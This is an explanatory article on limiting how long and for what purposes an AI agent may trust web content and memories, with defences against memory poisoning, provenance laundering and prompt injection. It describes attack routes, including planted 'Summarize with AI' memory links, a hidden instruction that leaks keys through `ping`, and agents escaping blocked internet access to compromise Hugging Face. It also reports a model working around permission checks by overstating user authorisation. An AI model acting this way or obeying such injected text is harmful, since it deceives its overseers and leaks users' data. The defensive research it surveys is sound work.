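Only the vendor's server can close the gap completely, because it can compare the price and accept the order in one atomic step. Conditional requests, which programs can also use to avoid downloading unchanged pages, make this possible because the server tests the condition before it changes anything. Fielding explains in the 2014 version of the standard that this prevents one person's edit from accidentally overwriting another's. But Strauss pointed out on the standard's mailing list that a server may ignore the condition, so the assistant can't assume that a website will apply it.

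Newer shopping protocols apply the same idea to orders. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* combines UCP with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as follows:

1. The shop's server sends the items and total with a digital signature, which proves that the shop offered those terms.
2. The user approves the signed terms. The user can also set limits in advance and let the agent approve terms within them.
3. Before completing the order, the server verifies its own signature and compares the approved terms with the current ones.

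If the total has risen from $400 to $480 since the approval, the terms no longer match and the server should reject the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code, not an LLM, to make these checks. It also links the approval to the signed offer with a hash. Exact matching works well here because the offer is a fixed record, with no banners or scripts to change it.

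The signature doesn't show that the price is fair, and the protection depends on the shop's software following the rules. The assistant should take the price from the signed offer rather than the product page, since UCP only recommends that the two match. Even an agreed price expires, because an order session lasts six hours by default.

If the accounting vendor doesn't support such a protocol, the harness can read the total on the final checkout page, check it against the cap just before clicking, and compare it with the vendor's confirmation afterwards. The last comparison can't prevent an overcharge, but it gives the firm a chance to cancel the order or ask for a refund.

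## Trust in saved copies, summaries and memories

On Monday the accounting vendor's page lists $40 per user, and the assistant saves the note "Accounting program, $40 per user" in its memory. The firm's grant for the price section ends at 18:00. After that, the harness stops the assistant from quoting the page without another check, but not from quoting the note. In June the note may still be there, looking like something the office manager told the assistant.

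The grant covers particular content, and a summary of that content is new content. If the harness saves an exact copy of the page, it can use the copy's hash to find the grant and stop using the copy when the grant ends. A summary has a different hash and often no address, so the harness can link it to the grant only if it recorded the link when the assistant wrote the summary.

### Recommendations planted through a link

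In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and links in emails to try to plant favourable notes about themselves in AI assistants' memories. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and then remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some tried to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free software makes the buttons easy to add to a site.

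These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

When an attempt succeeds, the company has in effect issued its own trust grant. The saved note covers everything the company publishes and has no end date. It may also lead the assistant to trust comments that strangers post on the company's site. Users can usually view and delete saved memories, but they first have to suspect something is wrong.

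Many systems might follow the rule of trusting whatever arrives in the user's message. The link also gets around this rule, because the user clicked the button but did not write the request. A harness that follows the rule needs to treat pre-filled text as untrusted until the user has seen and approved it.

### Three ways to lose an untrusted origin

Laundering happens when content passes through something the system trusts and the system loses track of the content's untrusted origin. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent reads the page during research and saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list.

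That example uses the agent's own summary, one of three routes that Louck describes:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent rewrites outside content as a note. The suspicious wording disappears, and the note seems to come from the agent.
- **Repetition by a trusted tool.** An attacker types false bank details into a sales enquiry form. The firm's customer database later returns them, and the agent trusts the database.
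- **Manufactured agreement.** An attacker publishes the same claim on several pages. The agent saves them all and counts them as independent support.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often a model's summary hides where its content came from. In the first task of each test, an agent read outside content that contained a suggestion, such as resuming a certain workflow in future, and a model condensed this into a memory. In the second task, the agent retrieved the memory while working on something else. An attack succeeded if the memory alone led to a high-risk action that the user had not authorised, such as a payment or a deletion. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a kind of confirmation.

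| Model that wrote the memory | Invented cases: attacks succeeded | Invented cases: memories laundered | AgentDojo cases: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo cases: memories laundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27% | 87% | 5% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 87% | 8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
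| Mistral-7B | 80% | 90% | 5% | 97% |

In the cases based on the AgentDojo benchmark, nearly every memory lost the record of its source, even when few attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate is therefore weak reassurance, because the untrusted content stays in the memory store without its source and an AI system may act on it in a later task.

The test conditions made laundering likely. The prompts asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the models to keep track of sources, and all six models are small and were old by late 2026. Larger models may not do much better, though. In a separate test with memories derived from runs of Llama-3.3-70B, every attack succeeded when the system had no defence.

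Asking the model to mention the source in the note gave no protection by itself. With Qwen2.5-3B, attacks on the invented cases succeeded 97% of the time with such notes and 87% with ordinary ones. Filtering ordinary notes for signs of their source made no difference, because summarizing had already removed those signs.

Xu and colleagues therefore keep the source in a separate record that the model cannot edit. Their defence ranks sources from unknown and external, through trusted tools and the user's history, up to information that the user has confirmed and the system's own data. As with the labels in FIDES, a claim $q$ in memory $m$ has no more authority than the weakest of the observations $o_i$ behind it:

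$$\text{auth}(q,m)\preceq\min\{\text{auth}(o_i):o_i\in\text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares this authority with the risk of the action. A search can rely on external content, but a payment, a deletion or a password change needs the user's recorded confirmation for the same target.

No attack succeeded against this defence when the records were intact, and legitimate actions went through. Both results follow almost directly from the design, because the gate requires a confirmation that every attack lacked and every legitimate high-risk action had. The tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions. When the team forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.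 When the team marked 10% of risky actions as harmless reading, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

The team's design lets a confirmation have an expiry date and a limit on amounts, but the experiments used only a plain yes or no. The team leaves time-limited confirmations to later work.

### Why the text of a memory is not enough

A better detector might seem to remove the need for separate records. Louck argues that it cannot, for any defence that judges a memory by its content or by links that laundering can break. Let $D$ be a defence that labels each memory $x$ as untrusted, agent-written or trusted, in rising order, and let $\tau$ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defence is "malleable" if, for some memory,

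$$D(\tau(x))\sqsupset D(x)$$

In other words, laundering raises the memory's authority without the consent of the user or any trusted party.

Summarising a text changes its content, so it can also change the verdict of a defence that judges content. To see whether a stricter cut-off would help, Louck had models score memories for malice and tried a range of cut-offs. The only one that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest cut-off that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded.

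A defence can instead follow recorded links from a memory back to its sources. This fails if the summary drops the link and the system treats a missing link as harmless. Treating a missing link as untrusted reduced successful summary attacks from 78% to zero in Louck's tests, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin. It did not help when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's content, because the recorded link led to that tool, and 74% of these attacks still succeeded.

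Louck instead proposes fixing each item's label when the system saves it, based on the channel it came through, and passing that label on to everything derived from the item. FIDES passes labels on in this way within a task, and Louck's method extends this to later sessions. The method still requires a record of what each note came from. But the harness makes that record at the time and treats the output of any tool that received untrusted input as untrusted, so no model has to reconstruct the origin later. Louck accepts that a derivation record kept this way would be an example of the same method.

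The theorem has three parts:

1. If authority depends on content, or on a derivation link that a change of content can break, an attack exists. The attacker gets untrusted text saved, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent then acts on the paraphrase.
2. If the system does not record the origin when it saves an item, an attack exists.
3. If authority follows the recorded origin, and only independent trusted parties or a fresh authorisation from the user can raise it, no attack exists.

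All of this assumes that the system labels every item correctly. Louck also assumes that an attacker cannot forge a label, break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user gives authorisation. The planted links that Microsoft found would make correct labelling harder, because their text arrives in the user's own message.

The program TLC checked the three parts by examining every state of a small model with three places for memories, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. The check of the third part covered 3,270 states. TLC also confirmed, for a model of fixed size, that no single step can break a condition that guarantees safety. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of memories and sessions, but leaves a full machine-checked proof to future work. Further exhaustive tests covered the actual code that makes the decisions.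 None of these checks can show that a real system labels its channels correctly.

Louck also compared five policies on eight models from six companies.

| How the system decides whether to act on a memory | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| By content | 0% | 68% |
| By derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control that trusts its memory | 84% | 68% |
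| By recorded origin | 0% | 0% |

All five policies allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had corroborated. Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival policies, so the table mainly confirms what their rules imply.

### Who can raise trust

Under Louck's rule, an untrusted value can determine a payment or another consequential action only if at least two independent trusted parties support the value or the user authorises the action. The user's authorisation works once and covers one tool, value and amount. Web pages that repeat the value do not count as support, no matter how many there are.

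Two parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate management and no shared source of data. A firm's own vendor register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same supplier would not. In Louck's tests, attacks that compromised one trusted party never succeeded. Compromising two independent parties defeated the threshold of two in 67% of runs, but a threshold of three stopped those attacks.

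The rule works well for the accounting vendor's bank details, which the firm can check in its register and with the bank. It is much less useful for the price, because the vendor is the only original source and every other site that lists the price probably copied it, so the office manager would have to approve the price each time. Louck has not measured how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine decisions.

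The defence has two gaps that matter for limited trust. It restricts only actions, so untrusted memories can still influence answers, including the recommendations that companies tried to plant through links. It also never lowers a memory's trust once two parties have raised it, so their support for a bank account in March would still count in December, even if the vendor had closed the account in July.

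### PerMIT's reply and its approvals

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) answered Louck in October in *PerMIT*, which presents their own memory system. They point out that the version of information-flow control in Louck's comparison treats everything it retrieves from memory as trusted. Its failures therefore do not show that every use of CaMeL, FIDES or similar systems would fail in the same way.

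The objection is fair. A version of FIDES that saved its labels with the memory would not start by wrongly treating the memory as clean. Louck chose not to save the labels because these systems were designed for single sessions. The result is a warning to anyone who adds memory to such a system without saving the labels, but it isn't evidence against the technique.

PerMIT trusts only text that the user types or that passes an approval gate. The agent that plans and acts can refer to untrusted memories but cannot read them, so a quarantined model searches them. Before the agent uses a value, the gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects it. Text that the user pastes is untrusted, and a pre-filled request from a link should be untrusted too because the user did not type it.

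The team proved two properties of the single-user system and checked the core of both proofs in Lean. One is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool. The other covers answers as well as actions. If two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ have the same typed input and random choices, and $\text{DT}$ is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, then

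$$\text{DT}(\rho_1)=\text{DT}(\rho_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Beh}(\rho_1)=\text{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

where $\text{Beh}$ is the agent's behaviour. Hidden memories can therefore change what the agent does only by changing something on that record. This goes further than Louck's guarantee, but it gives no protection from a false recommendation that the user approves. In the team's tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of delayed memory attacks, no attack succeeded when a model reviewed the values.

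The approval is broader than a trust grant. Jiang and colleagues state that it covers an exact value and a named tool, but does not restrict the task, the purpose, the time, the other details of the call or which argument the value fills. If the office manager approves "40" for the ordering tool because it is the price per user, the assistant could later use the same approval to order 40 user licences.

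The approval also has no set end. It lasts as long as the system keeps the local copy of the value, so a price that the manager approved in March would still pass the gate in December. The team chose this so that a user never has to approve the same value for the same tool twice. They outline an optional lease after which the user would have to approve the value again, but they have proved nothing about it. If a lease lasted a month, a value in constant use would need about 12 approvals a year instead of one. The outline also measures leases in counts of events or protocol periods rather than clock time, so the firm would still need another way to end a grant at 18:00.

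PerMIT also lets people share approved memories. Once enough users have endorsed an entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without approving it themselves. The endorsements have to be "fresh", meaning that each comes from someone with no earlier logged decision on exactly the same text. This prevents one person from voting repeatedly and, together with limits on how many identities an attacker can obtain, makes agreement harder to fake. But freshness doesn't depend on the age of the text, so a new reviewer can give a fresh endorsement to a price list from 2021.

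The shared store eventually drops entries for lack of use rather than for being outdated, so an old price could remain if many assistants keep requesting it. If reviewers later reject an entry, the system withdraws it from the shared store but leaves every copy that a user has personally approved, so those users can go on using the rejected value.

### Trust scores that fall with age

Some memory systems lower confidence in a memory gradually instead of ending it on a set date. Without measures like these, a planted memory becomes only slightly less harmful over time. When Louck ran up to eight other sessions between the planting of a memory and its use, attacks on an undefended agent still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time.

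Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If nothing updates the fact for time $t$, each probability moves towards an even split:

$$p_t(v)=\lambda^t p_0(v)+\frac{1-\lambda^t}{n}$$

Here $p_0(v)$ is the starting probability of value $v$, $n$ is the number of possible values, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly confidence fades.

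The formula moves all the probabilities towards the same number without changing their order, so the most likely value stays the same. If $40 is the most likely price today, it will still be the most likely price in ten years, though with a lower probability. An assistant that always uses the most likely value would therefore never stop using $40.

The firm could require a minimum probability $\theta$ before the assistant acts. As long as $\theta$ is above $1/n$ and below $p_0$, this turns the declining score into an end date:

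$$t^*=\frac{1}{-\ln\lambda}\,\ln\frac{p_0-1/n}{\theta-1/n}$$

Suppose there are three possible values, $\lambda$ is 0.99 a day and the minimum certainty is 0.90. A price stays usable for 8.4 days if the system's initial certainty about it is 0.95, and for 14.7 days if it is 0.99. These illustrative figures show that the end date depends on the system's initial certainty, which an attacker may be able to influence.

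Singh found this weakness in trust that a system infers from content. One version of Nous estimated reliability from words that express certainty or doubt, and it gave a confidently worded false statement a score of 0.96. Singh instead calculates one reliability score from the source and another from the content, and uses the lower, so confident wording cannot raise an item above the limit for its source. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, every attack succeeded against simpler memories, but none succeeded against the version that uses the lower score. This protection requires the system to track untrusted origins through summaries, and Singh has not built that tracking.

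Another problem is that in Nous, confidence in a claim fades only until the next update, so an attacker can keep it from fading away by repeating the claim every week. A fixed end date prevents this, because only a new check of the source can extend the grant.

Unlike end dates, scores can help weigh conflicting statements. On a test with contradictory and outdated information, Singh's system got 100, compared with 67 for a memory that always kept the latest statement and 90 for a model that read the raw memories. On ordinary conversations, which rarely contained such conflicts, weighing the evidence made no difference. The firm could use a score to choose between two current prices, and an end date to decide whether it may still use either one in an order.

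### What a derived note inherits

The rule that Xu and colleagues apply to authority extends naturally to time and purpose. None of these papers states the extension in full. A derived item should take the earliest expiry and the narrowest use of its sources. If source $i$ has permitted uses $U_i$, end time $e_i$ and cancelling events $R_i$, the derived item has

$$U=\bigcap_i U_i,\qquad e=\min_i e_i,\qquad R=\bigcup_i R_i$$

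Suppose the firm now lets the assistant use the vendor's price section to set the amount in an order as well as to answer questions. A second page describes the vendor's support, and the assistant may only report what that page says. The assistant combines the two pages in one note: "$40 per user, telephone support included."

| | Price section | Support page | Combined note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Report; set the amount in an order | Report | Report |
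| End of the grant | Monday, 18:00 | Friday, 18:00 | Monday, 18:00 |
| What ends it early | A change to the price section | A change to the support page | A change to either |

On Monday afternoon, the assistant can use the note to answer the office manager, but it must take the price for an order from the price section. On Tuesday it can't use the note at all, even for the statement about support, although the grant for the support page runs until Friday. To renew the note, the harness must check the price section again, because rereading the note would only confirm that the assistant had once written it.

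Two separate notes would avoid most of this loss, since each would inherit from one page. But the separation has to start before the model writes anything, because if one model reads both pages together, hidden text on the support page could change the price the model attributes to the price section. The harness can prevent this by giving each page to a separate model call, or by checking that the number in the note also appears in the price section.

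The rule becomes expensive when a note draws on many sources. Suppose an assistant writes a market summary from 20 pages, each of which changes every 30 days on average. With a 5% tolerance, the grant for each page lasts about 1.5 days, so the summary also gets 1.5 days. By the end of that time, if the pages change independently, the chance that at least one of them has changed is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

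The earliest expiry is therefore too late if the firm wants a 5% risk for the summary as a whole. The summary would have to expire after about 1.8 hours. Combining pages also narrows the permitted uses. If each page independently has a 90% chance of allowing a certain use, the chance that all 20 allow it is 12%.

A profile of a user or a market that an assistant builds over months could draw on hundreds of pages, so under this rule it would almost always be out of date. It is more practical to store short claims with their own sources and write a new summary when someone asks for it. If a summary has to last, a person could review it and issue a new grant. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar review of combined memories, in which approving the parts does not count as approving the whole, but they have not tested it.

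### Deleting what a page left behind

If the firm learns that the vendor's page was false, it has to find every note that came from the page, directly or through other notes. The record used to pass on expiry dates can also be followed in the other direction to find these notes. Without that record, the firm can only search for wording similar to the page's, which a summary may have changed.

Deleting a page and all its notes from an assistant's memory does not remove the page from a model that was trained on it, so the assistant may still repeat the old price. The same can happen if someone later trains a model on conversations that mention the price. Developers therefore have to decide before training whether to include short-lived content in the training data.

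## What a working system needs and what it costs

A trust grant has an effect only if software checks it each time the assistant uses the vendor's page or a note based on that page. Most of that software is routine to write. The harder parts are deciding what should happen when a grant ends and asking people few enough questions that they still read them.

### The record and the program that enforces it

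The checks should run in the harness rather than in the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor like Trident's permits or rejects each action.

The monitor has to cover every route to an action. If the firm's harness checks the ordering tool but not the browser, the assistant can place the same order in the browser. The paper recounts an incident in which OpenAI had blocked agents' direct internet connections during internal evaluations, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The agents reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, which made requests on their behalf, and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

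The assistant must also be unable to edit the grants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and an assistant trying to complete an order has the same reason to extend an expired grant.

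Only a named person should be able to issue a grant. At the firm, the office manager could issue grants for prices and for orders up to $500, and whoever looks after the computers could issue them for installation commands. The assistant may only request a grant.

When the assistant works by clicking, the harness may receive only the click's position on the screen, not the price or the payee. The firm can solve this by using an ordering tool with separate fields for the product, number of users, price and payee, and letting only that tool submit the vendor's checkout form.

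The harness also needs a reliable clock and should never take the time from a web page or the model. If the clock is an hour slow, every grant lasts an hour too long. If someone sets it back a day, grants that expired during that day become valid again, so the harness should record the latest time it has read and stop if the clock shows an earlier one.

A complete record for the vendor's page might look like this:

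| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant number | 1 |
| Content | The price section of the vendor's pricing page |
| Approved values | Accounting program, $40 per user, US dollars, one year paid in advance |
| Provenance | The page's full address, fetched by the harness on Monday at 10:00 |
| Evidence | A saved copy of the section's text and its hash |
| Permitted uses | Report the price to staff; set the price per user in an order to the vendor on file, up to $500 per order and three orders a day |
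| Start and end | Monday 10:00 to Monday 18:00 |
| Ends early if | The harness learns that an approved value or the domain's owner has changed, or the manager withdraws the grant |
| Issued by | The office manager |
| Renewal | Automatic for reports after a recheck; automatic for orders only if the price is within 10% of the last invoice |
| Derived items | The number of each note based on this content |

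The record lists only permitted uses, so nobody has to explicitly forbid bank details or installation commands. If a later check finds a difference, the saved text shows what changed.

A separate log should record each decision on one line, with the time, grant number, action, value and result. If the firm discovers Monday's price was false, it can use the log to find every order that relied on that price. The log should include refusals, because a sudden run of them could mean a rule is broken or someone is attacking the system.

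### When a grant ends

When a grant has expired, the harness can refuse the action, recheck the content, allow a less harmful use, or proceed with a warning. No single response suits all five uses of the vendor's page. The firm could match responses to uses as follows, though this is a proposal rather than an established practice.

| Use | After the grant ends | If the site doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
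| Open the page | Open it, but keep its text away from the other uses | Tell the user that the site is unavailable |
| Report the price | Recheck, then report | Give the old price with its date and a warning, for up to four hours |
| Put the price in an order | Recheck, then order if the new price meets the limits | Refuse, but offer to report the old price |
| Save the price for later | Recheck, then save | Save it only as a record of Monday's price |
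| Run the installation command | Refuse until a person approves the exact command | Refuse |

If the harness always refused when a recheck failed, an attacker could stop the firm from buying anything by overloading the vendor's site. The attacker could also put up a copy of the page elsewhere and wait for the assistant to find it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. The harness would refuse to order from the copy too, because the copy has no grant, but an office manager with a deadline might approve the order.

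Suppose the assistant instead always proceeds when a recheck fails. An attacker who got one false price approved could then keep the assistant using it indefinitely just by blocking the rechecks.

A permanent exception for one harmless-looking action can be just as dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address that `ping` looked up.

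The four-hour limit on old prices prevents the system from using them indefinitely with a warning attached. An attacker who blocks every recheck gains four hours at most, and each answer in that time includes the date of the price. The same limit applies during an ordinary outage at the vendor. The firm would want a longer limit for an evacuation order, because an old order with its date is usually more useful than no answer.

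The harness should treat a failed recheck differently from one that finds a change. If the site doesn't respond, the old price of $40 may still be right. If the page now lists $48, there is no reason to quote $40 as the current price, even with a warning.

### Two days with one price

Suppose the office manager issues the grant above on Monday morning, and the vendor raises its price that afternoon. The last column shows what would happen if the firm had only put the vendor's site on an approved list.

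| Time | What happens | Rule that acts | With an approved-site list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The harness reads a price of $40, and the manager issues the grant | The grant covers the price section and two uses until 18:00 | The assistant may use the whole site, including the installation command |
| Monday 10:20 | The manager orders for ten users | The harness rechecks the price, takes the payee from the vendor record and allows a $400 order | The order also costs $400, but the page could have supplied the bank account |
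| Monday 10:25 | The assistant saves the note "$40 per user" | The note inherits the grant's uses and its 18:00 end | The note has no end |
| Monday 16:00 | The vendor raises the price to $48 | None, because the harness doesn't know | None |
| Monday 17:00 | A colleague asks for the price, and the assistant answers $40 | The grant still permits the answer | The colleague gets the same wrong answer |
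| Monday 18:00 | The grant ends | Expiry also stops the use of the note | Nothing changes |
| Tuesday 9:00 | The manager requests ten more licences | The harness withholds the note, reads the page and finds $48 | The assistant uses the note and expects to pay $400 |
| Tuesday 9:05 | The new price is 20% above the last invoice | The renewal rule requires the manager's approval | Nobody asks the manager |
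| Tuesday 9:10 | The manager accepts $48 | The harness creates a second grant, rechecks the price and allows a $480 order | The vendor charges $480, which is $80 more than expected |

The grant didn't prevent the wrong answer at 17:00. With an eight-hour limit, the firm accepts that reports may be up to eight hours out of date, and it would need a shorter grant if that mattered. An order at 17:00 would have been safe because the harness rechecks the price before each order.

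That recheck would also have helped the firm with the approved-site list. If its harness had compared the total at checkout with the expected $400, it would have detected the increase on Tuesday without an expiry date. An expiry date is most useful when no such check follows, for example if the colleague puts the saved price in next year's budget.

Renewing a grant has to create a new record. If the harness instead moved the end of Grant 1 to Tuesday evening, the note listing $40 would become usable again. With a second grant, the old note stays expired, and the assistant can use it only to answer questions about Monday's price.

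The software accounts for very little of the cost. The harness fetched the page four times, twice to issue a grant and twice before an order, which comes to $0.04 at the one cent per automatic check assumed earlier. The manager made two decisions about the grants. If each took only $1 of working time, the manager's time would account for 98% of the total.

### What memory defences cost when nobody attacks

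Looking up a permitted use or comparing two times takes no model at all. Checks that do use one cost tokens, and any check can withhold good content. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured both costs for four defences of an agent's memory on ordinary conversations with no attacks:

- Sanitisation blocked text that matched any of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- The provenance check blocked anything that didn't come from the user.
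- Anomaly detection had a model judge each turn of a conversation before the agent saved anything from it.
- The reranker had a model judge each of the ten memories retrieved for a question and drop those it distrusted.

The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversational memory. Each set-up ran three times, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite performed every step except the grading.

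| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Provenance check | 0% | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Anomaly detection | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points |
| Reranker | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 points |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories judged | +4.7 points |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test was too small to rule out a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are not a benefit of the defences, because blocking one turn changes which memories the agent creates afterwards, and in one conversation accuracy changed by 9 points under the provenance check, which had blocked nothing.

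An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models. The remaining 1.5 points could have been due to chance.

The reranker also withheld useful memories, which the accuracy figures did not show. It dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only 2 had content that gave any reason for distrust. Another 26 were harmless and relevant to the question, and in 3 of those cases the agent lost an otherwise correct answer. The reranker received each memory as a short fragment, without the question or the conversation it came from, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

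These figures are only partial evidence about trust grants. The provenance check couldn't block anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where text came from and the test treated all of it as coming from the user. The check's lack of drawbacks in this test therefore can't be expected to hold for agents that depend on web pages. The study didn't test expiry.

Security checks can reduce task completion much more when the work depends on outside content. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo benchmark result in which false alarms from an injection detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, with no attack under way. This two-fifths drop is close to the loss from the simple label checks in the FIDES tests.

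### Approval fatigue

A person can resolve cases that software can't, but people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run.

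In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on how permissions were set up. Among the first 94 participants, the set-up in which people wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the one that kept a person in the loop. Only 16 of the 94 were policy writers, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more.

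The firm therefore shouldn't expect the office manager to write grants from scratch. The harness can propose a narrow grant with the value, source, permitted uses and end time filled in, and the manager can accept or shorten it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show how far an action can be reversed, which would help the manager see why running a command deserves more attention than reporting a price.

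The same study warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. If a harness widened a grant because the manager had accepted the last twenty prompts, it could be relying on approvals the manager gave out of fatigue.

Grants can reduce the number of prompts if they renew automatically in ordinary cases. At three orders a working day, approving each order would mean about 750 prompts a year. If the harness prompts the manager only when the price has moved by more than 10%, and the vendor changes its price once a month, there would be at most about 12 prompts a year. The manager is more likely to read a monthly prompt about a price rise than the third identical prompt of the day. But most orders now go through under the 10% rule without a prompt, so the manager needs to review that rule from time to time.

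### What products limit

Products available in 2026 already limit some of what an agent may do. Copilot CLI and Codex, the command-line coding agents from GitHub and OpenAI, let a user approve one action or give broader permission for a session or longer. Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces many approval prompts with an automatic check of each action, and Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a mode called "Act without asking".

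| Control | Does it limit purpose? | Does it limit time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exact-address check | Yes, to automatic fetching | No |
| Approval of one action | Yes, to that action | Yes, it ends with the action |
| Approval for a session or longer | Less, because it covers more actions | Only if the user chooses a limited period such as a session |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | Partly, by judging each action | No, it has no grant that expires |
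| "Act without asking" | No | No |

These controls govern the agent's actions but don't set an expiry date for the facts it uses, so an agent with permission to place one order could still base it on last month's price. Caches such as FreshCache stop reusing a page after a certain age but don't restrict which parts of an action the page may affect.

Site permissions also rely on the browser to keep sites apart. Since 1995, the same-origin policy in browsers has largely prevented one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. A list of approved sites doesn't prevent this if both sites are on it. Granting access only to the sites needed for the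 current task would at least reduce the data an injection could reach.

A harness that records the manager's approval also needs evidence that the manager gave it, because an approval is worth little if another program can fake it. Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome and start one of its nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's email and calendar. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical in "Act without asking" mode, where the reading happens silently.

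The uneven coverage is understandable, because a developer can easily tell when an agent is about to run a command but has no general way to know how long a price on someone else's website will stay correct. OpenAI presents its address check as one safeguard alongside model training, monitoring and continued attempts to break its own defences.

### Whether better models make this unnecessary

This system would hardly be worth building if developers could train models to resist bad pages. Models have improved quickly, but in February 2026, a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

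Its successor, Opus 5, did far better. Anthropic says the model's largest gain in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection. The news site The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of injections hidden in content.

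In OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks succeeded when the attacker wrote to the model directly, compared with 3.77% when the attacker's instructions were in content such as emails and web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own tests, not the probability of a breach in real use.

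A result of zero also leaves room for doubt. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the highest success rate compatible with no successes, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be

$$1-0.05^{1/129}\approx 2.3\%$$

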